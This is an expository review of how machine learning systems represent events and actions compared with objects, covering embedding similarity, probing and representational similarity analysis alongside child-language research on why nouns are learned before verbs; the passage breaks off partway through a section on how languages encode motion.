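# How machine learning systems represent events and actions compared with objects

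## Objects, events and actions, and how a model can be said to represent them

Machine learning systems that work with text, pictures, video or robot arms handle objects, such as dogs and cups, as well as events and actions, such as chasing and pouring. Experiments are needed to find out whether a system represents both in the same way and equally well, but the results are hard to interpret without some agreement on what an event is and what it takes for a model to represent one.

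Suppose someone films a woman slicing bread. A single frame from the middle of the film shows the woman, a knife, a loaf and a board, with her hand around the handle and the blade partway through the crust. Most viewers would guess that she is slicing, and they would usually be right, but she could also have stopped, be posing for the camera, or have got the knife stuck. Only the sequence of frames shows the blade moving, the cut deepening and the slice coming away. If the film is played backwards, the frames are the same, but the slices join up into a whole loaf. A system could therefore label the film correctly from the kitchen, the knife and the bread alone, without using any information about what changed or in which order.

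### Things that exist and things that happen

For *What we mean when we say semantic* (2024), Reilly, Shain and colleagues brought together 52 specialists to draft and vote on definitions of 17 contested terms. Ninety-eight per cent endorsed defining a concept as a relatively stable unit of knowledge that captures what the items in a group have in common and what sets them apart. The items may be events or states as well as objects.

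An object concept is a concept of a kind of thing, such as a woman, a knife or a loaf. An event happens over a stretch of time and has participants, the people and things that take part in it. In the film, these are the woman, the bread and the knife. An action is an event that an agent brings about, so slicing is an action, but a loaf going stale is only an event. A verb is a kind of word, such as "slice" or "chase", that often names an event but does not have to.

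According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002), philosophers usually say that objects exist while events occur, and distinguish the two by how they relate to space and time. A loaf has fairly clear boundaries in space, but it is hard to name the moment when the dough became a loaf. A slicing has a fairly clear start and finish, but it is unclear whether its boundaries in space include the woman's shoulder or the board. On the standard view, the whole loaf is present at every moment of its existence, whereas a slicing has different parts at different times, so a photograph can show a loaf but only a stage of a slicing.

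Quine and others disagreed, holding that objects extend through time just as events do. On their view the difference is one of degree, and "object" is the word for whatever changes slowly and holds together. The dispute matters little for experiments on models, because a difference of degree is enough for asking whether a system handles objects such as loaves better than events such as slicings.

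The group that Reilly and colleagues convened defined event semantics to include perceptual and motor representations of events as well as conceptual and linguistic ones. One member, Evelina Fedorenko, dissented and reserves the term for representations that depend on neither language nor perception. Another member, Liuba Papeo, raised a related worry about a brain region that responds differently to scenes of helping and of hindering. The figures also move differently in these scenes, so the region may be sensitive to trajectories rather than social goals. Similarly, a video model that distinguishes slicing from chopping may have a concept of each, or it may only detect the difference between a sawing motion and an up-and-down one.

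### Why nouns and verbs are a poor stand-in

Nouns and verbs correspond only loosely to objects and events, though they are a convenient way to study them because word lists are easy to obtain and dictionaries mark word class. Some nouns, such as "wedding" and "explosion", name events. *Events, Truth, and Indeterminacy* (Varzi, 2002) compares two sentences with the same structure, one about Lou's lovely hat and one about Lou's boring lecture. The hat is an object and the lecture is an event, but nothing in the grammar marks the difference. Some verbs, such as "know", name states. A state can last for years, but nothing in it unfolds, and it makes no sense to ask how long somebody's knowing the shortest way took.

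This affects what a comparison of nouns with verbs can establish. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) examined how language models learn the two classes from text disrupted in different ways. Replacing words hurt the models' performance on nouns most, and shuffling word order hurt their performance on verbs most. The result is informative about word classes, but it does not directly show a difference between objects and events, because some of the nouns tested do not name objects. For example, one noun item has the model complete "can you sing happy …" with "birthday", and a birthday, like a wedding, is not an object.

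A better design separates nouns for objects from nouns for events. *Argument Structure and Morphological Factors in Noun and Verb Processing* (Garbin, Collina and Tabossi, 2012) reports brain scans of twelve Italian speakers as they decided whether strings of letters were real words. The words included object nouns such as *medaglia* (medal), event nouns such as *pianto* (crying), and verbs such as *dormire* (to sleep). The researchers matched the three groups for frequency, length and how easily people can picture the meaning. Event nouns produced a different pattern of activity from object nouns, and the pattern partly overlapped with that for verbs. The paper also cites earlier work on three patients whose brain damage had left them with particular trouble producing verbs. These patients did better with object nouns than with event nouns, and no better with event nouns than with verbs.

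The numbers are small. Invented words with the same endings produced much the same activity as the real words in each group, so part of the pattern probably comes from the form of the words rather than their meaning. Still, the study shows that nouns are not a uniform condition.

Matching for frequency was a sensible precaution. *Grammatical Class Effects Across Impaired Child and Adult Populations* points out that nouns are usually more frequent than verbs and easier to picture, and either difference could make verbs look harder. *Neural Representation of Chinese Word Classes* cites patient studies in which an apparent deficit with verbs shrank or disappeared once researchers controlled for both. The concern about frequency also applies to language models, which are trained on more examples of frequent words, whatever those words mean.

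### The systems

Four types of system come up repeatedly, and all of them work with embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word, a sentence, an image or a video.

Language models learn from text by predicting a missing word or the next one. A model trained on text alone is exposed to slicing only through sentences about it.

Image-text models such as CLIP and SigLIP learn by matching pictures to captions. Training moves each picture's embedding closer to the embedding of its own caption and further from those of other captions. What the model learns about a picture therefore depends on what people choose to mention in captions.

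Self-supervised video encoders turn a clip into an embedding and learn from video without labels or captions. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes one trained on more than a million hours of video. During training, the system receives a clip with some patches hidden and predicts the embedding of the hidden parts from the visible ones. *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (2026) explains that VideoMAE, an earlier encoder, instead reconstructs the missing pixels.

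Robot policies map what a robot currently senses to what it should do next. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes the input as camera images and the state of the robot's own body, sometimes with an instruction in words, and the output as a short sequence of upcoming commands. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) distinguishes vision-action models, which need no instruction, from vision-language-action models, which follow one. Developers usually build the latter by further training a model that already handles images and text. In robotics, an "action" is a motor command, expressed as a row of numbers, so a robot issues many of them while performing a single action in the ordinary sense, such as slicing a loaf.

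The way a system was trained can affect how it represents the film of the woman and the bread. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) reversed, mirrored or re-timed video clips and measured how the embeddings changed. The same edit shifted the embeddings of different videos in a common direction 20 to 100 times more consistently in V-JEPA than in SigLIP, which is an image model. A video encoder trained to match text behaved like SigLIP even though it combines information across frames, so access to the whole sequence was evidently not enough to produce consistent shifts. The training objective is the likelier explanation, because matching a caption seldom requires a model to detect the direction of time.

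### Cosine similarity and probes

Two tools do most of the work in this field. The first is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two embeddings $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the embeddings' lengths. The result is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, 0 for embeddings at right angles and −1 for embeddings that point in opposite directions.

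Cosine similarity is convenient but not always trustworthy. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple linear models that can be solved exactly. In some of them the cosine similarities depended on a training setting, and in others the solution did not determine them, so they were arbitrary. Large networks are not linear models, but training them involves several such settings at once, and Steck and colleagues warn against using cosine similarity blindly. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) gives a simple way to check whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given text encoder. A common precaution is to rescale each entry of the embedding by its own average and spread, so that a few entries with very large values don't dominate.

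The second tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a model's embeddings. The researcher freezes the model, feeds it labelled examples (videos of slicing, videos of buttering) and trains the classifier on the resulting embeddings. If the classifier can label new examples correctly, the embeddings contain information about the label.

A probe may also score well by learning the task itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the ways in which a good score can mislead. Classifiers do surprisingly well even on the internal states of networks with random weights, and they can also memorise labels. Hewitt and Liang proposed controlling for memorisation by training the probe again on randomly assigned labels and subtracting that score from the original. If a probe reaches 88 per cent on the real labels and 80 per cent on the random ones, the eight-point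 gap is a better guide to the model than the 88 per cent score. In their tests, the gap tended to be large for linear probes and small for more flexible ones. This matters for video encoders because the standard test of V-JEPA 2 uses a four-layer probe.

### Three claims about one model

When someone writes that a model "represents slicing", the claim could be any of three, and each needs its own evidence.

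The claim that a model represents an action may be about its behaviour, such as answering that a woman sliced the bread when asked what she did. Users care about the answer, and a wrong one matters whatever is happening inside the model. But the model may have inferred a right answer from the knife and the loaf rather than from the action itself. Partly for this reason, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) chose not to question their models in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* They were also concerned that a model could fail by misunderstanding the question.

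Information about an action may be readable from a model, as when a probe can distinguish slicing from buttering in clips it was not trained on. This does not establish that the model uses the information. Belinkov describes experiments in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still recover the property from the models.

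The claim may instead be that the information shapes which inputs the model represents as similar. Two films of slicing, by different people in different kitchens, then have closer embeddings than a film of slicing and a film of buttering by the same person at the same table. This is a much stronger requirement than readability, and a model can fail it badly while meeting the other two.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network trained to report two yes-or-no features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The network reported both correctly on every new example in the test, yet the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variation in its internal states and the hard one for about 5 per cent. This imbalance predictably distorted comparisons between networks. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one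 trained on the easy feature alone, and very different from one trained on the hard feature alone. Even networks trained only on hard features did not look particularly similar to one another.

Language models show a similar pattern with the roles of participants in an event. Denning and colleagues found that similarities between the models' representations of sentences followed grammar more than who did what to whom, although a classifier could recover the roles from some internal components of one model. Likewise, if the order of events in a video is a hard feature and the kitchen where they happen is an easy one, a video model could represent both reliably while the similarities between its representations mostly reflect the kitchen.

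### Comparing two learners

To find out whether two learners (two trained systems, or a system and a person) agree about a set of concepts, researchers can compare which items each learner treats as alike. They cannot compare the embeddings directly. The internal states of BERT, an early language model, are 768 numbers long and those of Llama 2 are 4,096, and the tenth number in one has nothing to do with the tenth in the other. Representational similarity analysis instead describes each learner by a table of distances between items, then compares the tables. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) supplied standard software for this method.

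The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the procedure on four action words, which make six pairs. For each pair, it gives the cosine similarity in a language model and in a video encoder, and the rank of each similarity among the six for that model. The video encoder would get an embedding for each word by averaging over clips of that action.

| Pair | Language model | Rank | Video encoder | Rank | Difference in rank |
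|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slice–chop | 0.82 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| pour–stir | 0.60 | 2 | 0.58 | 3 | 1 |
| chop–stir | 0.52 | 3 | 0.66 | 2 | 1 |
| slice–stir | 0.44 | 4 | 0.35 | 5 | 1 |
| slice–pour | 0.31 | 5 | 0.40 | 4 | 1 |
| chop–pour | 0.28 | 6 | 0.22 | 6 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation turns the last column into one score. With $m$ pairs, no ties and rank differences $d$,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 4}{6\times 35}\approx 0.89$$

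A score of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Ranks are useful because the raw numbers are not on a common scale. One model's similarities may all fall between 0.7 and 0.9, while people's ratings may run from 1 to 100, but both lists can be ranked.

To test whether the two learners agree as well about objects as about actions, a researcher would repeat this with object words and compare the two scores. Pooling all the words into one list would be a mistake, because the score could be high just because both learners separated objects from actions, even if they disagreed about every distinction among the actions.

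To judge whether 0.89 is a high score, we can break the link between the two learners and compare the scores that result. We keep the language model's table as it is and swap the labels in the video encoder's table, so that, for example, "slice" in one lines up with "pour" in the other. Four words allow 24 pairings, of which one is correct. Five of the 23 wrong pairings still score above 0.5, and the best reaches 0.66. Only the correct pairing reaches 0.89, so the chance of doing that well by luck is one in 24, or about 4 per cent. This is weak evidence, which is why real studies use many more words. They also sample the shuffles instead of listing them all. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) reports rank correlations of cosine distances tested against 1,000 shuffles, and *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) used 10,000 for a related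 comparison. The second study moved each item's row and column together, which preserves the table's internal geometry. Scattering the individual similarities at random would destroy it.

A score above the baseline rules out only chance. Two learners will score well above it even if they group slicing with chopping only because both happen near cutting boards.

It does become necessary when the models differ in size. In the toy example the 24 scores average exactly zero, but some other common measures give unrelated embeddings a positive score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves this, and shows that the score grows as the embeddings have more dimensions relative to the number of items. A larger model can therefore look better aligned just because of its size.

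Model depth can also inflate the scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For a model of 32 layers and one of 36, that means 1,152 comparisons, and the highest of 1,152 chance scores will be well above the average one. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by running the same search on every shuffle, so that the best real match is compared with the best chance matches.

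## Are nouns easier to learn than verbs because objects come ready divided?

Children's first words are mostly nouns. In *Why Nouns Are Learned before Verbs*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1982) attributed this to what the words refer to. She argued that people perceive objects as separate things before they have words for them, whereas the relations between objects can be grouped in many ways, and languages differ in how they group them. This is one reason to expect learners to agree more readily about objects than about actions. The account doesn't depend on the learner being a child, so it should also apply to a machine that learns from pictures and text.

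### Gentner's argument

When a dog runs across a room, its head, legs and tail stay together while the background changes. Gentner calls this a highly cohesive collection of percepts, and claims that people everywhere treat such collections as objects and name them with nouns. Gentner (2006), in *Why Verbs Are Hard to Learn*, cites experiments by Spelke and Baillargeon in which infants had stable object concepts in their first year. A child who can already pick out the dog only has to attach a word to it.

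The dog's run also has parts: the movement itself, where it starts and ends, its speed, the gait, and whether anyone made the dog go. These parts don't hold together the way the dog's legs and head do. "Run" groups the movement with the gait and leaves out the destination, while "enter" groups it with the destination and leaves out the gait. Both groupings fit what the child sees.

Gentner locates the difficulty in "packaging and lexicalizing" relations rather than in noticing them. In one set of experiments that Gentner cites, infants watched an animated star move along the same path in four different ways. By 10 to 12 months they could pick out the common path, and by 13 to 15 months they could pick out a common way of moving across four different paths. When no verb was used, infants of 9 to 12 months could also tell an action they had seen several women perform from a new one. But when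 an experimenter named the action with an invented verb and then asked which new woman was doing it, even three-year-olds failed.

If perception does not determine how the elements of an event are grouped into a verb's meaning, languages can group them differently. Gentner drew this point from the linguist Leonard Talmy, who had shown that verbs of motion usually express the manner of movement in English, the path in Spanish, and the shape of the moving thing in Atsugewi, a language of California. Gentner therefore claims that the meanings of verbs vary more between languages than the meanings of concrete nouns do, and calls this relational relativity. The claim that objects come ready divided is called the natural partitions hypothesis.

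If nouns are easier to learn for this reason, they should lead in children's early vocabularies whatever the language, and children should go on making mistakes with verbs after they have started using them. Melissa Bowerman recorded a child of two years and nine months who pulled a bowl closer and said "I come it closer so it won't fall". The child evidently understood the event but had not yet learned that English "come" leaves out the person who causes the movement.

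The hypothesis applies only to concrete nouns and to the names of people and animals, not to nouns like "wedding", which names an event, or "uncle", which names a relation.

One premise can also be false while another is true. Relations might be hard to group even if every language grouped them in the same way, and an experiment on English alone can support the claim about perception without testing relational relativity.

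### Chasing and fleeing

When a fox runs after a rabbit, the fox is chasing and the rabbit is fleeing, so a film of the chasing also shows the fleeing. *When it is better to receive than to give* (Fisher, Hall and colleagues, 1994) discusses several verb pairs of this kind, including "give" and "receive" and "lead" and "follow". The verbs in each pair describe the same participants, movements and causes from different points of view.

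People can flee a city without the city chasing them, so a patient observer might eventually tell "flee" from "chase". Fisher and colleagues doubt that this helps. Close to a third of the verbs that adults use with young children refer to something that is not happening at the time, as when a parent says that Granny is coming next week. A learner has to ignore many such mismatches to learn "come", and would also ignore the rare scene of fleeing without chasing. Gleitman et al. (2005), in *Hard Words*, therefore count verbs like "flee" and "chase" as an obstacle in principle to learning from scenes.

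The pair is good evidence that a scene doesn't always determine which verb applies, but it isn't evidence for relational relativity, because children learning English have to learn both verbs.

An object can also have more than one name. *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning* (Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues, 1998) mentions a toy in one of the study's films that was equally an elephant, a puppet and a toy. Observers tend to settle on "elephant", which is usually what the speaker meant. They have a default for events too, but when a scene fits two verbs, the default is right for only one of them. Fisher and colleagues showed children such scenes and asked what an invented verb meant. The children leaned towards the reading with a causal agent, such as giving over receiving.

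The grammar of the sentence largely overrode this preference. "The rabbit is biffing the ball to the elephant" suggests giving, and "the elephant is biffing the ball from the rabbit" suggests receiving, though the scene is the same. A language model is trained on many such sentences, while an image encoder trained without captions sees none, so the two might differ more in how they represent chasing and fleeing than in how they represent foxes and rabbits.

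### Guessing words from silent video

Gillette and colleagues tested adults, who certainly have the concepts of eating and wanting. This ruled out the possibility that children start learning verbs late mainly because their minds are immature, rather than because of something about verbs.

The study used videos of four mothers playing with toddlers aged 18 to 24 months, and tested the 24 nouns and 24 verbs that the mothers used most. The sound was removed and a beep marked each point where a mother had said the chosen word. Each clip began about 30 seconds before the word and ended about 10 seconds after it. The 84 undergraduate participants knew whether the missing word was a noun or a verb. They guessed after each of six beeps for the same word, then gave a final answer. Each participant did this for eight nouns and eight verbs.

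The final answer was right for 45 per cent of the nouns and 15 per cent of the verbs. Nobody identified "know", "like", "love", "say", "think", "have", "make" or "pop". Without those eight, the score for verbs rises to 23 per cent, still about half the score for nouns. Very lenient scoring, which accepted "hold" for "give", produced scores of 52.5 per cent for nouns and 25.9 per cent for verbs.

More evidence helped participants identify nouns much more than verbs. By the end, the most popular guess was correct for 15 of the 24 nouns but only 6 of the 24 verbs. For the other 18 verbs, participants increasingly guessed words such as "look", which fitted every clip because it fits almost anything a mother and toddler do together.

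The gap between nouns and verbs varied across the researchers' three word lists, and on one list it nearly disappeared. That list included some awkward nouns, such as "Mommy", which participants rarely thought to guess, and "hat", which in most of the clips referred to a visor that a child was using to carry a basketball.

Gentner reads the experiment as support for natural partitions because it shows that the noun advantage does not depend on learners' immaturity. Gillette and colleagues drew a different conclusion. In a second experiment, 60 other undergraduates rated how easily each word called up a mental image. The ratings predicted which words people could identify from the silent films, and once the researchers accounted for them, whether a word was a noun or a verb made no detectable difference. The first experiment may therefore have shown only that people can learn words for visible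 things by looking.

This objection is serious, but the word list weakens it. In the main set of ratings, every noun except "thing" was rated more imageable than every verb except "hammer", so a regression can barely separate the effect of imageability from that of word class. A cleaner test would compare nouns and verbs that are equally imageable, but mothers' most frequent words do not include enough of those. Among the verbs alone, the more imageable ones were easier to identify (a correlation of 0.43), but that is compatible with both views.

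The two explanations may also overlap. "Ball" is easy to picture partly because a ball is a cohesive thing, and "go" may be hard to picture because no single movement corresponds to it. Gentner replies that children learn even fairly concrete verbs, such as verbs of motion, later than nouns they hear less often. This is a fair reply, though it depends on judging those verbs to be concrete enough.

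#### What sentences add

In a third experiment, Gillette and colleagues gave 120 undergraduates different kinds of information about 24 verbs from a second set of films, with 20 people in each condition.

| Information given for each verb | Verbs identified |
|---|---|
| Silent video | 7.7% |
| The nouns from each sentence, in alphabetical order | 16.5% |
| Silent video and the list of nouns | 29% |
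| Sentences with invented nouns and verbs but the grammar intact | 51.7% |
| Sentences with only the verb replaced | 75% |
| Sentences with only the verb replaced, and silent video | 90.4% |

Grammar alone, with every noun and verb replaced by nonsense, helped people identify verbs more than the video and the nouns together. From grammar alone, they identified 90 per cent of the verbs for mental states and perception, such as "think" and "see", which a camera cannot record, and 40 per cent of the others. This fits the finding that shuffling word order harms language models' learning of verbs more than their learning of nouns.

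The participants already spoke English, so they were recognising verbs they knew. The percentages show how much information the scenes and sentences contain for someone who can use it. A child or an untrained network has to work out the grammar as well.

#### Saying a verb at the wrong moment

Apart from their meanings, verbs are also hard to learn because what people say may not match the events a child sees. Fisher and colleagues describe a child who pushes a toy car, then carries it over to show Granny, who beams. The mother says "Go show Granny what you're doing", and adds that Granny will think the child is very good at pushing the car. The mother mentions the pushing last, although it happened first, and "think" matches nothing visible.

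Ebert and Pavlick (2020), in *A Visuospatial Dataset for Naturalistic Verb Learning*, measured the size of this problem. Eighteen people did chores in a virtual kitchen and described what they were doing as if to a small child. Five-second clips from around the moment a word was spoken showed the named object or action for an average of 80 per cent of noun uses and 40 per cent of verb uses. The clips always showed holding when people said "hold", but never showed eating when they said "eat", because people talked about eating when they were not doing it. Models trained on the recordings learned verbs only marginally better than chance. The models were small and the corpus was 152 minutes long, so this result is weak evidence about current systems. The clip figures still hold, and the mismatch they show between words and what is on screen is a problem for any system that learns from narrated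 video.

Better timing may not be enough, however. For their third experiment, Gillette and colleagues asked judges to choose the stretch of silent video that best explained why the mother had used the verb. These clips showed the relevant act but lasted only about 20 seconds, and viewers did worse than with the longer clips of the first experiment. Viewers seem to have needed the wider situation to work out what the mother was talking about.

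### Verb-rich languages

If nouns are easier to learn because objects come ready divided, the noun advantage should appear in every language. English is a poor test of this because its verbs change form more than its nouns do and often sit mid-sentence, where they are less noticeable. So researchers turned to languages that seemed to favour verbs.

In Korean the verb comes last, and speakers often drop nouns. Gopnik and Choi asked parents about their children's early words and concluded that Korean children show no noun advantage. Tardif recorded children learning Mandarin, which has no endings on nouns or verbs, and found that they used at least as many verbs as nouns.

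Gillette and colleagues reply that, in Choi and Gopnik's own data, Korean children produced slightly more nouns than verbs even though their mothers used twice as many verbs as nouns. Gentner cites a detailed Korean study by Pae, in which children with vocabularies of 51 to 100 words averaged 49 nouns and 4 verbs.

The Mandarin result seems to have come from how the words were counted. Tardif's first estimate, based on what children said in an hour of recording, gave children aged two years and eight months a vocabulary of fewer than 80 words, which is implausibly low. Tardif, Gelman and Xu later used a checklist and found that children six months younger knew more than 300 words, with twice as many nouns as verbs. They also found that estimates from recordings varied a great deal with what the child was doing.

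The mix of words on a checklist can shape its results, which is a problem for Gentner's evidence from Tzeltal, a Mayan language with many verbs of narrow meaning, including one for eating soft things such as bananas. Gentner and colleagues drew up a list of 283 nouns, 207 verbs and 104 other words. Five children produced an average of 175 of the nouns and 133 of the verbs, which Gentner reports as a clear noun advantage. But those averages are 62 per cent of the listed nouns and 64 per cent of the listed verbs, so the children's vocabularies had almost exactly the same balance of nouns and verbs as the list. In Gentner's defence, the researchers built the list from words that local women thought a small child might know, so it may already reflect a noun advantage. They also counted some verbs more than once in different forms. Even so, the Tzeltal count is weaker support for a noun advantage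 than it first appears.

Experiments that teach children new words avoid the problem of counting. Imai, Haryu and Okada showed children a person doing something unfamiliar with an unfamiliar object, and described the scene with an invented noun or verb. Japanese children extended the noun correctly to new scenes at three, and the verb at five. Children learning Mandarin did not extend the verb correctly until eight. The noun advantage is large, but the results also suggest that Mandarin helps verb learners less than Gentner had supposed. Without endings to mark verbs, children may find it harder to tell which words are verbs.

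On balance, the evidence suggests that children learn nouns more easily than verbs, though the size of the advantage depends on the language. Snedeker, Brent and Gleitman (2001) report that nouns lead even in Italian, Korean and Hebrew, although the most common verbs are more frequent in speech to infants than the most common nouns. Gentner (2016), in *Language as cognitive tool kit*, says that later studies have largely supported the claim across languages. Gentner is a party to the dispute, but both sides accept that the speech children hear matters.

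None of this settles why children learn nouns before verbs. Children everywhere hear more concrete nouns than concrete verbs, and adults everywhere may be careless about when they say verbs. To test the claim about perception, researchers need a way to measure how cohesive the referents of nouns and verbs are without asking people.

### Measuring nouns and verbs in embeddings

Zhou, Tarr and Yurovsky (2023), in *Quantifying the Roles of Visual, Linguistic, and Visual-Linguistic Complexity in Verb Acquisition*, used trained networks to study this question. They took 210 nouns and 210 verbs from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have marked the objects and the relations between them. For a noun such as "dog", they cropped the photograph to the dog, and for a verb such as "ride", to a box around everything taking part, such as the rider and the horse.

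ResNet-50, an image network trained without labels, turned each crop into an embedding. For text, the researchers took 51-word passages from Wikipedia with the target word in the middle, and BERT, an early language model, produced an embedding of the word in that context. Neither network had trained on the other's kind of data, so any agreement between their embeddings had to come from the pictures and the text themselves.

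Two of the measures describe each kind of embedding separately. Let $x_{i1},\dots,x_{iP}$ be the embeddings of $P$ examples of word $i$, let $c_i$ be their average, and let $N$ be the number of words. Then

$$\text{variability}_i=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j}\lVert x_{ij}-c_i\rVert$$

$$\text{discriminability}_i=\frac{1}{P(N-1)}\sum_{k\neq i}\sum_{j}\lVert x_{ij}-c_k\rVert$$

Variability is the average distance from an example to the centre of its own category. Discriminability is the average distance from an example to the centres of all other categories. On Gentner's account, the pictures for a noun should lie close together and well away from the pictures for other nouns.

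In the image embeddings, verbs were more variable and less discriminable than nouns, and both differences were large. In the text embeddings, verbs were again less discriminable but no more variable than nouns, so the extra variability of verbs was specific to the images.

The difference in discriminability between nouns and verbs is probably larger than it looks. When the examples of a category are more spread out, they tend to be farther from the centres of other categories as well as from their own. The average squared distance to another centre is exactly the squared spread of the examples plus the squared distance between the centres. In the images, verbs were more spread out than nouns but still scored lower on discriminability, so their centres must be closer together than they appear from the raw scores.

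#### Alignment strength

The third measure, alignment strength, is the rank correlation between two tables of cosine similarities, one for pictures and one for text. The earlier example with "slice", "chop", "pour" and "stir" used the same procedure. Here, 210 words give 21,945 pairs. A high score means that words with similar pictures also tend to occur in similar sentences.

Zhou and colleagues also reported relative alignment strength, the percentage of shuffled pairings that score lower than the correct one. They computed both measures with one picture and one passage per word, and then with averages over eight of each.

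| | Nouns | Verbs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, one example of each kind | 0.027 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Shuffled pairings beaten, one example | 75.6% | 59.8% | 15.8 points |
| Correlation, eight examples of each kind | 0.175 | 0.095 | 0.080 |
| Shuffled pairings beaten, eight examples | close to 100% | close to 100% | small |

With one example of each kind, both correlations were tiny. The correct pairing of verbs scored higher than only slightly more than half of the shuffled pairings, and half is what chance would give. With eight examples, both word classes improved greatly, and the correct pairing scored higher than nearly all the shuffled ones for both verbs and nouns.

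Zhou and colleagues emphasise this last result. They had expected pictures and text to group verbs differently. Because verbs did almost as well as nouns when compared with the shuffles, the team concluded that the main difficulty is extracting a stable category from such varied examples, and that there is no deep mismatch between how events look and how English uses verbs.

#### Why the gap in the correlations remains

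Verbs did not catch up with nouns in the correlations themselves. The verb score rose from a third of the noun score to a little over half, but the difference between the two scores grew from 0.018 to 0.080.

The correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. The comparison with shuffles measures whether the agreement is too large to be luck, and it cannot go above 100 per cent. The published test statistics imply that the shuffled scores in the one-example test had a standard deviation of a little under 0.03. If the spread is similar with eight examples, correlations of 0.095 and 0.175 are about three and six standard deviations above zero, so both beat practically every shuffle. Once both classes reach 100 per cent, the comparison with shuffles cannot show the difference between them.

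The correct pairing can also do better than the shuffled ones on coarse distinctions alone. If a system swapped "chase" and "flee" but got everything else right, only the 416 pairs that contain exactly one of these verbs would be affected, about 2 per cent of the total, and most of those would hardly change because the two verbs have similar neighbours. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss such local errors, noting that children may confuse "push" with "pull" but seldom with "run".

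The agreement is modest even for nouns. The squared correlation, which is the share of variation that the two orderings have in common, is about 3 per cent for nouns and 1 per cent for verbs. These figures are too low to support a strong claim that English verbs follow the way events look, but they do show that the division is not arbitrary, which counts slightly against the freest version of relational relativity.

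The remaining gap could reflect a real mismatch between pictures and usage, or it could be leftover noise. Averaging eight independent examples leaves an eighth of the random variance, which was larger for verb pictures to begin with. One test would be to average two separate sets of eight pictures for each word and measure how well the two averages agree. If they agree as well for verbs as for nouns, noise in the pictures does not explain the gap.

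#### Pictures and passages

When Zhou and colleagues averaged 20 passages per word, a single picture of each noun was enough for the correct pairing to beat almost all the shuffles. Verbs needed about eight pictures each to come close to that result. A single photograph seems to be more representative for a noun like "dog" than for a verb like "ride".

For nouns, eight passages and one picture gave a much better alignment than one passage and eight pictures, but for verbs the two combinations were about equal. This is the study's most direct support for Gentner's claim about perception, because we would expect it if objects come ready divided and learners only have to learn how people use the objects' names.

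The researchers also used the measures to predict the age at which children learn each word. Of their new measures, visual variability was the best predictor, followed by alignment strength and the variability of the text. But being a verb still predicted later learning even when the model included all of these, so something else about verbs delays them. The predictors did not include imageability, which mattered a great deal in the study by Gillette and colleagues. The choice of words reduces this problem somewhat, because annotators had to be able to see every verb in a photograph, so few verbs like "think" are likely to have been among the 210.

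#### How far the result reaches

Some features of the design favoured nouns. The researchers took the 210 most frequent nouns but every verb that appeared at least 20 times. A crop for a verb contains at least one participant and often two, so a horse in one picture of riding and a bicycle in another add to the variability regardless of how the action looks. The network's measurements therefore reflected the participants as much as the action, although one can reply that verbs are like this and that a child faces the same variation.

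The image network had also learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs gathered to illustrate nouns. Zhou and colleagues argue that training without labels keeps it from favouring particular categories. That addresses bias from the labels, but the photographs still mostly show single objects, and vision models often rely on objects even when the task is to recognise an action.

The study used only English text, so it cannot test whether verbs vary more between languages. Zhou and colleagues say that this needs a comparison across languages. They repeated the analysis with a second set of images, with similar results, and with videos, from which learning was more efficient. Both networks are old by the standards of 2026, but later comparisons of separately trained models use newer systems and are relevant to whether the gap has narrowed.

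The use of still photographs is the most important limitation for a theory about events. A photograph of a hand on a half-open door fits both "open" and "close", but a video would show which is happening. Video would not separate "chase" from "flee". When a fox chases a rabbit, the crop for either verb is a box around both animals, so the two verbs can have exactly the same picture or video.

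## How languages divide up motion and handling

Gentner claims that verbs vary more between languages than concrete nouns do, an idea called relational relativity. To test it, researchers need speakers of several languages describing the same events, or models trained separately on several languages. Most of the evidence concerns moving from place to place and handling objects, such as cutting them or fitting them together.

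### The bottle and the cave

Talmy, in *Lexicalization patterns* (1985), divides a motion event into four components. In "The bottle floated into the cave", the figure is the thing that moves (the bottle), and the ground is the thing it moves in relation to (the cave). The path is the course the figure takes with respect to the ground, here from outside to inside. The fourth component is the fact of motion, which Talmy lists separately because the same scheme covers things that stay still, as in "The pencil lay on the table". Talmy treats the manner, here floating, as a second event that accompanies the first. A cause can take the place of manner, as in "The pencil blew off the table".

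In "The hovercraft floated into the hangar", "floated" expresses both motion and its manner, and "into" expresses the path. "Float" doesn't always involve travel, since a hovercraft can float in place on a cushion of air. In the hangar sentence, the verb has a second meaning, roughly "move while afloat". "Kick" also has two meanings. "I kicked the wall" describes only what a foot did, but "I kicked the ball across the field" also describes the ball's motion.

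The Spanish counterpart is *La botella entró a la cueva flotando*, literally "the bottle entered the cave floating". The verb expresses the path, and a separate word, *flotando*, expresses the manner. Spanish has a series of such verbs, including *salir* (go out), *subir* (go up), *bajar* (go down) and *cruzar* (go across). Talmy notes that the extra word for manner can be stylistically awkward, so speakers often leave it out or let the context supply it.

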